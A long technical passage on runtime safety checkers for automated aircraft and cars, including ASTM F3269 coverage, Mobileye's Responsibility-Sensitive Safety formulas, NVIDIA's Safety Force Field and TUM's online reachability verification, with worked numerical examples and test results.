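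The coverage rule limits where the complex function may operate. For each backup controller, the designer works out the set of operating points at which it can assuredly keep the aircraft safe. For each checker, the designer works out the points at which it can assuredly detect misbehaviour. Calling these sets *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on for the backup controllers and *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on for the checkers, ASTM defines coverage as

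(*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …).

An operating point is covered if at least one backup controller and at least one checker work there. The designer must ensure that the system operates only at covered points. If a point is not covered, the designer can either develop the missing component or disallow operation there, according to Nagarajan and colleagues.

For the imagined cargo aircraft, part of the analysis might look like this:

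| Situation | Checker | Backup controller | Autopilot allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise over mapped terrain | Compares position and height with a terrain map | Levels the wings and climbs | Yes |
| Cruise in icing conditions | Compares position and height with a terrain map | None, because an iced-up aircraft may be unable to climb | No |
| Low flight near unmapped power lines | None, because the map omits the lines | Levels the wings and climbs | No |
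| Final approach | Measures deviation from the approach path | Abandons the landing and climbs | Yes |
| Last seconds before touchdown | Measures deviation from the runway centreline | None that engineers have verified | No |
| Rolling along the runway | Measures deviation from the runway centreline | Brakes to a stop | Yes |

The power lines show a weakness in the formula. The terrain checker cannot detect them, although the climb would avoid them. Because the checker is still running and the climb is still available, a designer who asked only whether some checker and some backup controller worked could mark the situation as covered. Nagarajan and colleagues' wording is stricter and requires a checker that can detect the misbehaviour and trigger a *suitable* recovery. In practice, the designer has to repeat the analysis for each hazard.

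ASTM notes that coverage can consist of disconnected pieces. In the landing example, the autopilot is allowed to fly the approach and steer along the runway, but not to perform the touchdown between them. Until engineers verify a way to abandon the landing in its last seconds, something else has to perform the touchdown.

### From fighter jets to a taxiing aircraft

ASTM's first worked example is automatic ground collision avoidance, which Auto GCAS performs on the US Air Force's F-16s. The complex function here is the pilot, who is licensed but may become disoriented or lose consciousness. After a recovery, the system returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is no longer heading for nearby terrain. Engineers have also adapted the design to light aircraft and drones.

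Avoiding collisions with the ground suits runtime assurance unusually well. Terrain stays where the map shows it, the air above it is usually empty, and the recovery is brief. The system also deals with only one hazard and provides no protection against collisions with other aircraft.

Nagarajan and colleagues describe three more of the standard's examples:

- Mike Vukas of the FAA contributed an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. Assured components bound it, and the pilot provides another backup, able to disengage the autopilot or simply take the controls.
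- Suresh Kannan contributed an experimental aircraft whose neural network learns how the aircraft's real motion differs from the designers' model. A human safety pilot serves as the catch-all backup, much as a safety driver does in a test car.
- Christoph Torens of the German Aerospace Center contributed ALAADy, a feasibility study of low-altitude cargo delivery. If the aircraft violates its geofence, the system terminates the flight to keep it away from populated areas.

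ALAADy also shows how the two rules interact. A small aircraft over empty land endangers few people, so the safety assessment can assign a lower level than it would for an airliner. The backup controller's job is also easier, because ending the flight is acceptable there. Over a city, the required level would be higher and that backup controller would be unsuitable.

The example closest to driving is a taxiing aircraft. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and a controller steers by that estimate. The network's errors must not take the aircraft off the runway or taxiway. Boeing set this problem for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, and Cofer's team at Collins built the protection against those errors.

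Three independent monitors also estimate the distance from the centreline. The first integrates GPS velocity and is normally preferred. The second finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate. The third integrates acceleration from inertial sensors and is used when neither of the others works. It starts from their last good estimate because its own errors build up over time. A selector uses the estimate with the highest confidence. Both the selector and the component that decides how to respond are generated by software from formal specifications, with a proof that they are correct.

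The system can let the aircraft continue normally, slow it down or halt it. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops. Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data and helps determine when normal operation can resume after an intervention.

Cofer's team deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer reports individual runs, not failure rates, so the results show only that the design can work.

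*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports how lighting affected networks on a similar task, estimating an aircraft's position and heading on a simulated runway. A network trained on morning images had an average squared error of 2.3 in the morning, 4.7 in the afternoon and 103 at night. A network trained on all conditions had an error of 15.7 at night, still more than four times its error in any other condition. A designer using F3269 could disallow night operation or provide a monitor that does not depend on the camera.

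The taxiing monitors had a fixed reference that a car's checker often lacks. A runway's position is in a database, so GPS alone can show that the aircraft is drifting off it. The programme's next problem, collision avoidance in flight, had no such reference, and Cofer's stated goal there was to guarantee separation *given assumptions about traffic behaviour*.

### The FAA's position

Regulators do not have to accept a published industry standard. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released in July 2024, treats runtime assurance as a research topic and lists three questions about it: whether the designers got the evaluation model right, why the secondary system is the backup instead of the primary system if it can guarantee safe performance, and how confident anyone can be in that guarantee.

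The second question has a good answer for ground collision avoidance, because a system that can only pull up cannot fly the aircraft to its destination. It is harder to answer for the taxiing aircraft. If GPS locates the centreline accurately enough to check the network, a designer has to explain why the aircraft doesn't steer by GPS. One possible answer is that the monitor only has to establish that the aircraft is still on the runway, which takes less precision than following the centreline.

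ASTM wants designers to be able to upgrade the complex function after certification with as little change to the approval as possible, which is one of the standard's main attractions. But in its roadmap, the FAA requires every new version of a learned system to go through safety assurance, and acknowledges that this limits how often a company can update the system. The two positions are compatible only if the FAA accepts evidence about the unchanged bounding components as most of the assurance for the new version.

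The FAA gives lower priority to systems that keep learning in service, like Vukas's autopilot, and expected methods for assuring them to remain in early research for more than three years. It encourages companies to start with applications where failure would do little harm, and describes small drones as ideal for gaining early experience. For runtime assurance, it planned to evaluate by the end of 2025 whether a digital twin, a simulated counterpart of the real system, could monitor an AI system in operation.

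*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on work done between 2021 and 2024, assesses runtime assurance as one way to reduce risk. It concludes that aviation still needs new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

Paul and colleagues, whose research the FAA sponsored, take almost the opposite approach to ASTM's. They assume that a runway alignment system needs level A and try to show that the neural network itself is safe, mostly from evidence gathered before flight. Their design has three cameras, each feeding its own network through a filter that rejects unfamiliar images. But they concede that a network may still give a wrong answer to an ordinary image unlike any it trained on, and that a later component may have to catch the error.

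In the report's example, the flight management system announces a failure when all three networks disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If the networks share a weakness from their training and make the same mistake, they will agree, and this check will not detect it. So even an attempt to assure the network directly needs something like a checker, and it faces the same problem of making that checker independent. The FAA has not adopted the report's conclusions as policy.

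### What transfers to cars

The coverage rule transfers well to cars. Developers already restrict automated cars to particular roads and weather, and the rule gives a reason for each restriction. A company that wanted to drive in fog would have to name a checker that can still detect a stopped truck in fog and a backup controller that can still respond. The intermediate command to slow down also transfers, since it gives the system more time without stopping the car in traffic.

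The recovery manoeuvres transfer less well to cars. An F-16 pulls up into a sky that is almost always empty, and ALAADy's aircraft comes down where few people live, but a car that brakes stays on the road with other vehicles behind it. Even on a runway, Cofer's team tried to minimise unnecessary stops.

Traffic also makes coverage harder to work out in advance. For terrain, an engineer can compute before the flight where a climb will clear the hills. In the earlier scene with the stopped truck, the checker detects the truck and the car has room to brake. If a heavy lorry is close behind the car, however, the same stretch of road, at the same speed and in the same weather, may no longer be covered, because braking hard enough to miss the truck could cause a collision from behind. The lorry may have arrived only two seconds earlier, and disallowing operation at that point does not help a car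 that is already there.

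## The view that a checker should enforce duties to other road users

Mobileye's engineers deal with the lorry close behind by working out each driver's duties. The lorry's driver has a duty to leave the car enough room to brake. The car has the same duty towards the vehicle ahead, so it brakes. If the lorry then runs into it, the lorry's driver caused the crash.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduced their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in the same paper as the billion-hour argument. They consider a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others in front, behind and on both sides. The car cannot stop the others from driving into it, and it could avoid such situations only by never leaving the car park. A checker therefore cannot guarantee that its car will never be in a crash, but they argue that it can guarantee that the car will never cause one.

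Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base RSS on the *duty of care* in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS turns this duty into inequalities that a computer can check. They want these rules to match how people understand the duty, to let the car drive normally instead of blocking traffic, and to be simple enough for a checker to apply without working through everything that might happen next.

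Each rule pairs a condition with a *proper response*. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) fits this pair into simplex by using the condition as the switching rule and having the backup controller carry out the proper response. The condition uses only present positions and speeds. A tutorial, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), describes this as crucial because it reduces a question about the future to a check that the car can make immediately.

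### The following distance

The first rule is not to hit anyone from behind. The rule uses the simplex formula for stopping distance, with the rear car's response time in place of the interval between checks. It then subtracts the distance that the front car covers while braking as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The rear car must be at least this far behind:

d = max(0, v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

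- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time.
- b_min is the weakest braking that the rear car will apply afterwards.
- b_max is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 8. The rear car covers 12.75 metres before it brakes, reaching 26 metres per second, and another 84.5 metres before it stops. The front car stops in 39.1 metres. The safe distance is the difference between the two cars' total distances, 58.2 metres.

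If the rear car can count on braking at only 3 metres per second squared, the safe distance rises to 86.4 metres, although the traffic looks exactly the same. The other assumptions matter too. In this table, the last column gives the number of cars that a lane could carry if each were 5 metres long and kept exactly the safe distance:

| Assumption changed | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
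|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 m | 1,420 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 30.0 m | 2,570 |
| Rear car brakes at 3 m/s² or more | 86.4 m | 980 |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 66.0 m | 1,270 |
| Response takes 1 second | 78.1 m | 1,080 |
| Front car may stop instantly | 97.3 m | 880 |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a high value for b_max is rarely wrong but makes the car very defensive. At the extreme, the car treats everything ahead of it as stationary. They want regulators to set the values, because these determine what drivers may assume about each other.

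*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the car, which makes the response time important. In the example above, each extra tenth of a second of delay adds about 4 metres to the safe distance.

### Sideways movement, priority and hidden road users

Cars in neighbouring lanes overtake each other without keeping a following distance, so RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. This distance must leave a small margin between the cars if both accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways until neither is getting closer. If the sideways acceleration is at most 0.2 metres per second squared and the sideways braking at least 0.8, two cars holding their lanes need about 6 centimetres plus the margin. If one is drifting towards the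 other at half a metre per second, they need 53 centimetres plus the margin.

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only when both the forward and the sideways distance are too short, and the proper response depends on which became too short last. If one car was following another in the same lane, the follower must brake. If the cars were side by side, whichever is moving towards the other must stop moving sideways, which rules out reckless cut-ins.

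At a junction, a car without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other car's path. As long as it can stop in time, the car with priority may drive normally. But under Mobileye's principle that "right of way is given, not taken", a driver with a green light must still brake, if there is enough room, for a car stuck in the junction after its own light has turned red.

RSS also covers road users that the car cannot see, provided that they behave reasonably. A car pulling out from behind a building has to assume that another vehicle may be approaching at any speed up to a limit that depends on the road and on who has priority. Without a limit, the car could never pull out, because a fast enough vehicle might always be approaching.

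The last rule applies when someone else has failed to respond properly. The car must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. It searches for a way to brake or swerve that breaks no duty to anyone else, on the assumption that the other driver will carry on as before.

### Why nobody crashes if everybody complies

The proof is an induction, like the one for simplex. It starts with the rear car parked at a safe distance behind the front car. The cars cannot collide while the distance stays safe. When it stops being safe, the rear car still has just enough room to respond and brake, provided the front car brakes no harder than b_max. The rear car therefore either regains a safe distance or stops without touching the front car. If it stops, it may not set off again until the distance is safe. In both cases the argument then repeats.

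The checker applies the rules to each nearby car separately. Each application limits how fast the automated car may accelerate, and the car obeys the strictest limit. The limits cannot contradict each other because no rule requires a car to speed up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a rule that would make a car accelerate when another approached quickly from behind, but pointed out that it could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front.

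The proof also covers road users who cannot see each other. If one vehicle hides two others from each other, that vehicle must respond properly to both. So if everyone follows the rules, nobody collides, which the paper calls "utopia".

### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

Two years later, NVIDIA, which supplies computers and software for automated cars, published a similar model. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives every road user a *safety procedure*. For a car, this means braking at no less than a set rate while following the lane or holding its course. The car's *claimed set* is all the space it might occupy at each future moment, whether it brakes at that minimum rate or as hard as it physically can. Before two claimed sets overlap, both road users must do at least as much to prevent the overlap as their safety procedures would.

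Suppose two cars approach each other head-on at 25 metres per second, and their safety procedure is to brake at 4 metres per second squared. Each needs the next 78 metres of road to stop, so neither has to act until they are 156 metres apart, when those stretches meet and both must brake. When one car follows another, only the follower has to brake, because braking by the front car would make the stretches overlap more. RSS needs separate definitions for these two cases, while the Safety Force Field derives both from one principle.

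The checker compares actions by calculating a *safety potential*, which is zero when the claimed sets are apart and positive when they overlap. It tests every combination of steering and braking, and blocks those that would reduce the potential less than the safety procedure would. The change in the potential splits into one part for each road user's own motion, so the car can do its share without predicting what the other will do. A claimed set never grows while its owner carries out the safety procedure, so if everyone begins the procedure in time, the sets never overlap and nobody collides.

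Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019) dismissed NVIDIA's model as a close replica of RSS and complained that NVIDIA had specified the safety procedure only for one overly simple example. The two proofs have much in common, and both depend on limits to other drivers' braking, but the models differ in ways that matter for a checker.

In a slow traffic jam, a driver changing lanes has to edge diagonally into a gap before being fully ahead of the car behind. At that point neither the forward nor the sideways distance is safe. Nistér and colleagues write that a model that checks these distances separately cannot allow this manoeuvre. Their model allows it because it tests whether the cars' claimed sets overlap.

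The models also differ on right of way. RSS includes it in the definition of a safe distance, so at a junction the checker needs data on whose light is green and which route each car is taking. Nistér and colleagues leave it to a separate layer. Their checker does not need to recognise a red light to brake for a cyclist who has run it. This leaves the checker with less to get wrong, but it does not make the car yield, so a car that stops in the middle of a junction and blocks everyone still complies with the Safety Force Field.

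### Who sets the numbers

Both models need figures for how other people drive. In April 2022 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE 2846-2022, a standard that lists the assumptions a developer has to consider. An overview by IEEE (2022) covers situations such as following a vehicle, driving beside one, meeting a crossing pedestrian, and approaching a junction with a blocked view. For each, the standard lists the quantities that need a limit. For example, developers must assume a maximum braking rate for the vehicle ahead when their car is following it, and a maximum sideways speed for a cyclist when their car is passing.

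The standard does not set values for these limits. The limits must cover behaviour that is *reasonably foreseeable*, which IEEE defines as technically possible and "with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". A measurable rate can be extremely low, so two companies could comply with very different values.

IEEE found only two such assumptions in existing regulation. Germany let developers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping classed any braking above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre, and IEEE interpreted that threshold as a limit on what is reasonably foreseeable.

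The values for pedestrians vary far more. IEEE's review of the literature lists an average speed of 1.8 metres per second for pedestrians at one junction, and a maximum of 12.4 for someone running across the road. A car travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h) takes 4 seconds to stop if it responds in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. In that time, the average pedestrian covers about 7 metres and the runner about 50. A car that allowed for the runner's speed would have to drive very slowly past almost every pedestrian in sight.

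IEEE claims too much in the overview when it describes 2846 as the only standard that provides a framework for acceptable risk, because the standard lists quantities without giving their values. But the list does make developers' assumptions easier to compare and dispute. IEEE's working group writes that the standard does not guarantee safety, and excludes errors in perception and prediction from its scope. The group has since completed an amendment and a companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, which describes ways to choose and validate the values (IEEE, 2024).

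### Ice, slopes and a gap in the formula

The most thorough early test of the following-distance rule came from a project funded by Intel, which owned Mobileye. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) confirmed the rule's formula for common situations but found cases that it misses. The formula compares where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision that happens before they stop.

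Suppose a lorry travelling at 15 metres per second can brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared. A car behind it is travelling at 25 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, with the same response time and acceleration as before. The formula gives a safe distance of 17.5 metres. But the car gains 21.3 metres on the lorry before their speeds match, so if it starts at the formula's distance, it hits the lorry while both are still moving. Mobileye's proof avoids this case by assuming the front car brakes harder than the rear one. Koopman and colleagues added a second calculation to cover it.

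Finding the right values for the formula is a bigger problem. The grip between tyres and road limits braking. In a bend, tyres use part of that grip for turning, and on a downhill slope gravity works against the brakes. With the original braking rates of 4 and 8, a 6% downhill slope raises the safe distance from 58 to about 70 metres. Two cars can have different grip even on the same stretch of road. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared track while the car behind, slightly to the side, is on ice.

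Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second under different braking assumptions. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more (*g* is gravitational acceleration, 9.8 m/s²) and the front car at no more than 1 g, the safe distance is 40.5 metres. If the rear car may manage only 0.05 g, as on ice, and the front car can brake at more than 1 g, the distance is 727 metres. Always keeping the worst-case distance would be safe, but other drivers would hardly accept such gaps on a dry summer day.

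Their solution is to divide driving conditions into many narrow categories, such as flat dry road or a hill with patches of ice. This makes the problem more manageable. RSS can then supply a proof within each category, but the guarantee holds only if the car has chosen the right one. The car would choose based on evidence. For instance, it might switch to a more cautious category before a bridge in near-freezing weather, or test its brakes from time to time.

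Some events violate the assumptions entirely. Koopman and colleagues mention a front car that hits a fallen boulder and stops faster than brakes could stop it, one that slides backwards down an icy hill, and a road suddenly covered in slime eels from a spilled cargo. Smaller errors in the assumptions can also cause crashes. In the first example, the rear car keeps 58.2 metres away because it expects the front car to brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared. If the front car brakes at 10, the rear car can hit it at about 28 kilometres an hour.

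### A blameless car can still crash

Under RSS, a car can be in a fatal crash without being responsible for it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian waiting at a crossing where the pedestrian light is red. The car has priority, so it may drive at normal speed and assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible for hitting them. It must still avoid the crash if it can, but it does not have to slow down beforehand.

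In another of their examples, a car follows a second car at a safe distance, and the second swerves at the last moment to reveal a stationary vehicle. The following car cannot stop in time and may have no room to swerve. Under RSS, it was entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping its own distance from any obstacle. The car that swerved broke a rule but was not in the crash, so responsibility is unclear. Mobileye considered requiring enough room to stop for a hidden vehicle, which is 45 metres at 30 metres per second with braking at 10 metres per second squared. It rejected the requirement because drivers on ordinary highways often leave much less.

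Other drivers also move into the gaps that RSS creates. If a car enters the middle of a 58-metre gap, the car behind is left with about 27 metres. The driver who cut in has the basic duty, but will rarely move back out, so the car behind has to restore the distance. If it slows by 2 metres per second, this takes about 16 seconds, long enough for someone else to cut in. A shorter safe distance would make cut-ins less common but would protect less against hard braking.

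*Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) measured how an RSS checker performed in simulated traffic with an unusually high rate of dangerous events. The checker could only brake, and it supervised a standard car-following formula instead of a neural network. The study compared it with a safeguard that learned to take the driving policy's own behaviour into account:

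| Result | RSS checker | Learned safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per 1,000 km | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Hard braking per 1,000 km | 92.6 | 58.3 |
| Estimated collisions per million km of ordinary driving | 8.0 | 4.8 |

The learned safeguard also raised the average speed by 5.5%. The collisions do not disprove the RSS theorem, which guarantees only that the car will not cause any, but they show that this guarantee can fall far short of preventing crashes. The hard braking suggests that the checker often intervened when a better-informed one would not have.

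Mobileye's answer to hard braking is to brake earlier and more gently. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) proposes this for cars with human drivers and shows that the guarantee against hitting the car in front still holds. This requires a longer gap. At 25 metres per second, a car that immediately brakes at 4 metres per second squared stops in 78 metres. If it takes 2 seconds to build up to that rate, it needs about 102 metres. Mobileye estimated that such a system would eliminate roughly 99% of front-to-rear crashes. The estimate does not come from tests, and it assumes that sensing, hardware and software fail in fewer than 1% of dangerous situations.

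Because RSS assigns responsibility, some people saw it as a way for Mobileye to avoid liability. Amnon Shashua, the company's chief executive, told reporters that the purpose of RSS was to define what safety means for an automated car, according to Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018). Without such a model, Shashua said, these cars would remain "a science project". RSS can also assign responsibility to the car. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes a simulated crash in which a pedestrian collided with a car's front corner, although the pedestrian's behaviour towards the car was proper throughout under RSS. Under the same rules, at least one side in a collision with no hidden road users must have responded improperly, so in this case the car must have done so.

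### Reasonable and unreasonable risk

Mobileye has since set out more explicitly which risks its cars may take, in a safety methodology that treats errors of perception and errors of judgement differently. Fewer perception errors always make a better system, because whether there is a car ahead is a matter of fact. Judgements such as whether to yield at a junction are partly a matter of opinion, and the safest choice is not always the best one. On a residential street lined with parked cars, the safest speed would be slow enough to stop even for a child who suddenly rode out on a fast electric bike. Nobody drives that slowly, because society accepts some risk in return for getting around.

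Mobileye wants regulators to define this *reasonable risk*, and aims for zero failures of judgement beyond it. A crash caused by someone behaving outside the assumptions does not count as a failure, so the target is easier to reach than it sounds. Less cautious assumptions would lower the number of failures without making anyone safer.

A later version of the policy partly closes this loophole. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, require the whole system to go at least as long between failures as human drivers, measured by accidents or harm. A car that was constantly in crashes would fail this requirement even if it was never at fault. They also require the system to eliminate unreasonable risk, because human averages include drunk and distracted drivers.

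In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) also reject "safer than a human driver" as a sufficient test, partly because a lower total risk can hide a transfer of risk from some people to others. The pedestrian at the red light may be an example. If automated cars caused fewer crashes overall but hit more people who stepped out unexpectedly, total risk could fall while pedestrians became less safe.

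In the 2024 version, the developer must disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. Outsiders could then challenge the developer's assumptions, such as what speed is reasonable for passing a waiting pedestrian or how hard the car in front will brake, before those assumptions fail on the road.

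## The view that every planned path should be verified before it is driven

RSS tests a few distances against a formula, but Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) wants the checker to compute, several times a second, all the road that other road users could occupy over the next few seconds. The car should follow only a path that stays clear of all of it. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) describes a trial of an early version on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University.

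Most planners predict what each road user will probably do and plan around that, so the path is safe only if everyone behaves as predicted. Set-based verification replaces the prediction with an *occupancy set*, which contains every place a road user could physically and legally reach by a given moment.

Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, argue that planned paths have to be verified while the car is driving, because traffic is too varied to check in advance. They use 63 numbers to describe a scene with ten other road users and five lanes. Even if each number could take only 20 values, there would be 20⁶³, or about 10⁸², different scenes, while an onboard checker has to deal with only the current one.

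### One cycle of the loop

In each planning cycle, the checker works through these steps:

1. It computes the occupancy sets of all the road users that the car has detected.
2. It follows the learned driver's intended path to the last point from which the car could still escape every occupancy set.
3. From that point it plans a *fail-safe path*, which brakes or swerves and ends in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
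4. If the first stretch and the fail-safe path both avoid every occupancy set, the car may set off along them, and the checker stores the fail-safe path.
5. If either fails, the car keeps to the path that the checker accepted in the previous cycle.

Safety follows by the same induction as in Black-Box Simplex, because the car starts parked and only follows paths that have passed the check. Althoff's group adds a way to test a path when nobody knows what the other road users intend. A stored path stays valid in later cycles because the checker tested it against everything other road users could do, including whatever they have done since.

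Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, and a car in the next lane, with its rear bumper 25 metres ahead, is travelling at 12. The other driver could change lanes and brake at 8 metres per second squared, stopping in 9 metres, so the checker has to allow for a stationary car 34 metres ahead.

The learned driver proposes holding its speed. The checker tests a plan to do this for half a second and then brake at 6 metres per second squared, with a delay of 0.3 seconds before the brakes respond. The car would cover 7.5 metres in the first half second, 4.5 during the delay and 18.75 while braking. The total is 30.75 metres, which leaves 3.25 metres to spare, so the plan passes.

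If the other driver stays in lane at the same speed, the gap shrinks by 1.5 metres every half second. The second plan passes with 1.75 metres to spare, and the third with 25 centimetres. The fourth fails, so the car starts the braking from the third plan. If the other driver had cut in and braked hard immediately after the third check, the car would have stopped 25 centimetres short of a collision.

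But the other driver carried straight on, so the braking was unnecessary. It was also brief, because half a second later the car had slowed to 13.8 metres per second and a plan to hold that speed passed verification. The more serious problem is that the car can never overtake, because whenever it gets close enough to try, the other driver might cut in.

If the shoulder is empty, a fail-safe path that swerves onto it can begin later than one that brakes. Moving 3.5 metres sideways at 8 metres per second squared takes about 1.2 seconds, including the same delay. At 15 metres per second, the car travels 18.5 metres in that time, but it needs 23.25 metres to stop. In a simulated motorway scene where a slower car might cut in, Pek and colleagues' fail-safe path leads onto the shoulder, and the whole check took 16 milliseconds.

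### Tests in Munich

Pek, Stefanie Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff published the group's best-known study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. According to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, their checker looked three to six seconds ahead. To save time, it used simplified models of road users that could move more freely than real ones, so the resulting sets covered everything real road users could lawfully do. The team tested the checker in simulations built from recorded drives in Munich. Althoff reported that it prevented accidents and did not make the car drive worse.

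Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* reports 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series, which stayed safe in all of them. In one, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds, weaved from side to side and accelerated to about 10 metres per second towards a foam car. The fail-safe path stopped the BMW just in front of it. In others, the BMW swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated vehicle that had cut in, and into the next lane to avoid a foam pedestrian whose movements were simulated. Each check took between 13 and 26 milliseconds.

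They also measured how often the checker would interfere in ordinary traffic. A human drove a 17-kilometre route near Munich four times one afternoon, and the team ran the checker on the recordings afterwards. In the drive with the most interventions, it rejected 101 of 6,157 plans, or 1.64%. Pek and Althoff examined each rejection by hand:

| Reason for the rejection | Number | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
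| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Very uncertain measurements | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | Yes |
| Checker did not know who had right of way | 33 | No |
| Software failed to find an existing safe path | 14 | No |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | No |

Pek and Althoff describe the rate of intervention as low, which is true per check, but the drives lasted only 23 minutes on average. The longest unjustified intervention took 1.75 seconds, or about eight checks, so the 54 unjustified rejections must have come from at least seven interventions. That is roughly one every three minutes. Adding right-of-way rules would remove most of them, and even the longest would have slowed the car by only 30%. But the checker was tested only on recordings of human driving, so the results don't show how often it would override a learned driver or how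 the traffic behind would respond.

Passengers may accept some interference from the checker. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) reports user studies with an adaptive cruise control system, which suggested that people felt safer and more comfortable with the checker than without it.

### Learned drivers inside the loop

The loop accepts a path from any source, including a neural network. As in simplex, Pek and colleagues would certify only the checker, whose prototype has a few thousand lines of code.

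When a network learns by trial and error, the checker can also remove dangerous options before the network chooses. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how Krasowski's team did this for lane changes. Their system computes the space the surrounding cars could occupy in the worst case and removes every lane change that would enter it. If no safe option is left, adaptive cruise control takes over. According to the survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers had applied this method only to networks that choose from a fixed list of actions. A network that outputs a steering angle or a whole path needs a different kind of check.

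*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses a large language model to propose driving actions. The model receives a description of the scene and ranks pairs of actions, such as stopping while staying in lane. A checker turns each pair into a logical formula, adds traffic rules, and computes the states the car could reach while satisfying all of them. If no such state exists at some point within the planning horizon, the checker moves on to the next pair. If every pair fails, or the model responds too late, the car follows a fail-safe path.

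Computing those states exactly is generally infeasible, so SanDRA computes a slightly larger set. If that set is empty, the action is impossible. Otherwise, a planner still has to find a path inside the set that the car can drive, so the fail-safe path remains necessary.

### Growing sets and the rules that shrink them

Occupancy sets grow quickly. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second can brake or accelerate at 5 metres per second squared, its front bumper could be anywhere along a 5-metre stretch of road after one second, and a 20-metre stretch after two. If cars can also change lanes, the occupancy sets of just a few can cover the whole road within seconds.

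Pek and Althoff acknowledge that a checker using these sets alone would often leave the car with no permitted path. To keep the horizon short, they verify only the first stretch of the intended path, together with the fail-safe path. By the time the car needs to go further, new measurements have ruled out most of what the other drivers might have done.

However, a short horizon requires firm braking. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) notes that a comfortable fail-safe path takes longer, so the sets must extend further into the future and the checker rejects more plans. As a compromise, it uses braking of 4 metres per second squared, which stops a car travelling at 15 metres per second in 3.75 seconds, twice as long as it would take at 8 metres per second squared.

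Heavy traffic also increases the number of sets to compute. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff start with coarse sets that are too large and refine them for as long as time allows. If time runs out, the car still has a conservative result.

The other way to shrink the sets is to assume that people obey the law. Pek and colleagues assume that nobody drives backwards in a lane, moves into a lane for oncoming traffic, or accelerates beyond a chosen speed. If a driver breaks one of these rules, the checker drops that assumption for that driver. But it can do so only after it detects the violation, and it computed the stored fail-safe path on the assumption that there would be none. When an oncoming car crosses the centre line, the induction no longer guarantees safety, and a safe path may not exist.

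Pek and Althoff reply that if a collision happens anyway, they can prove that someone else broke the rules. They also count cutting a car off as breaking the rules. A checker that assumed no one would cut in would let the car in the earlier example overtake, but would no longer protect it from a driver who cut in. The method therefore guarantees that the car will not cause a crash, as RSS does. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that people follow common-sense rules, but their own proof depends on people following traffic law.

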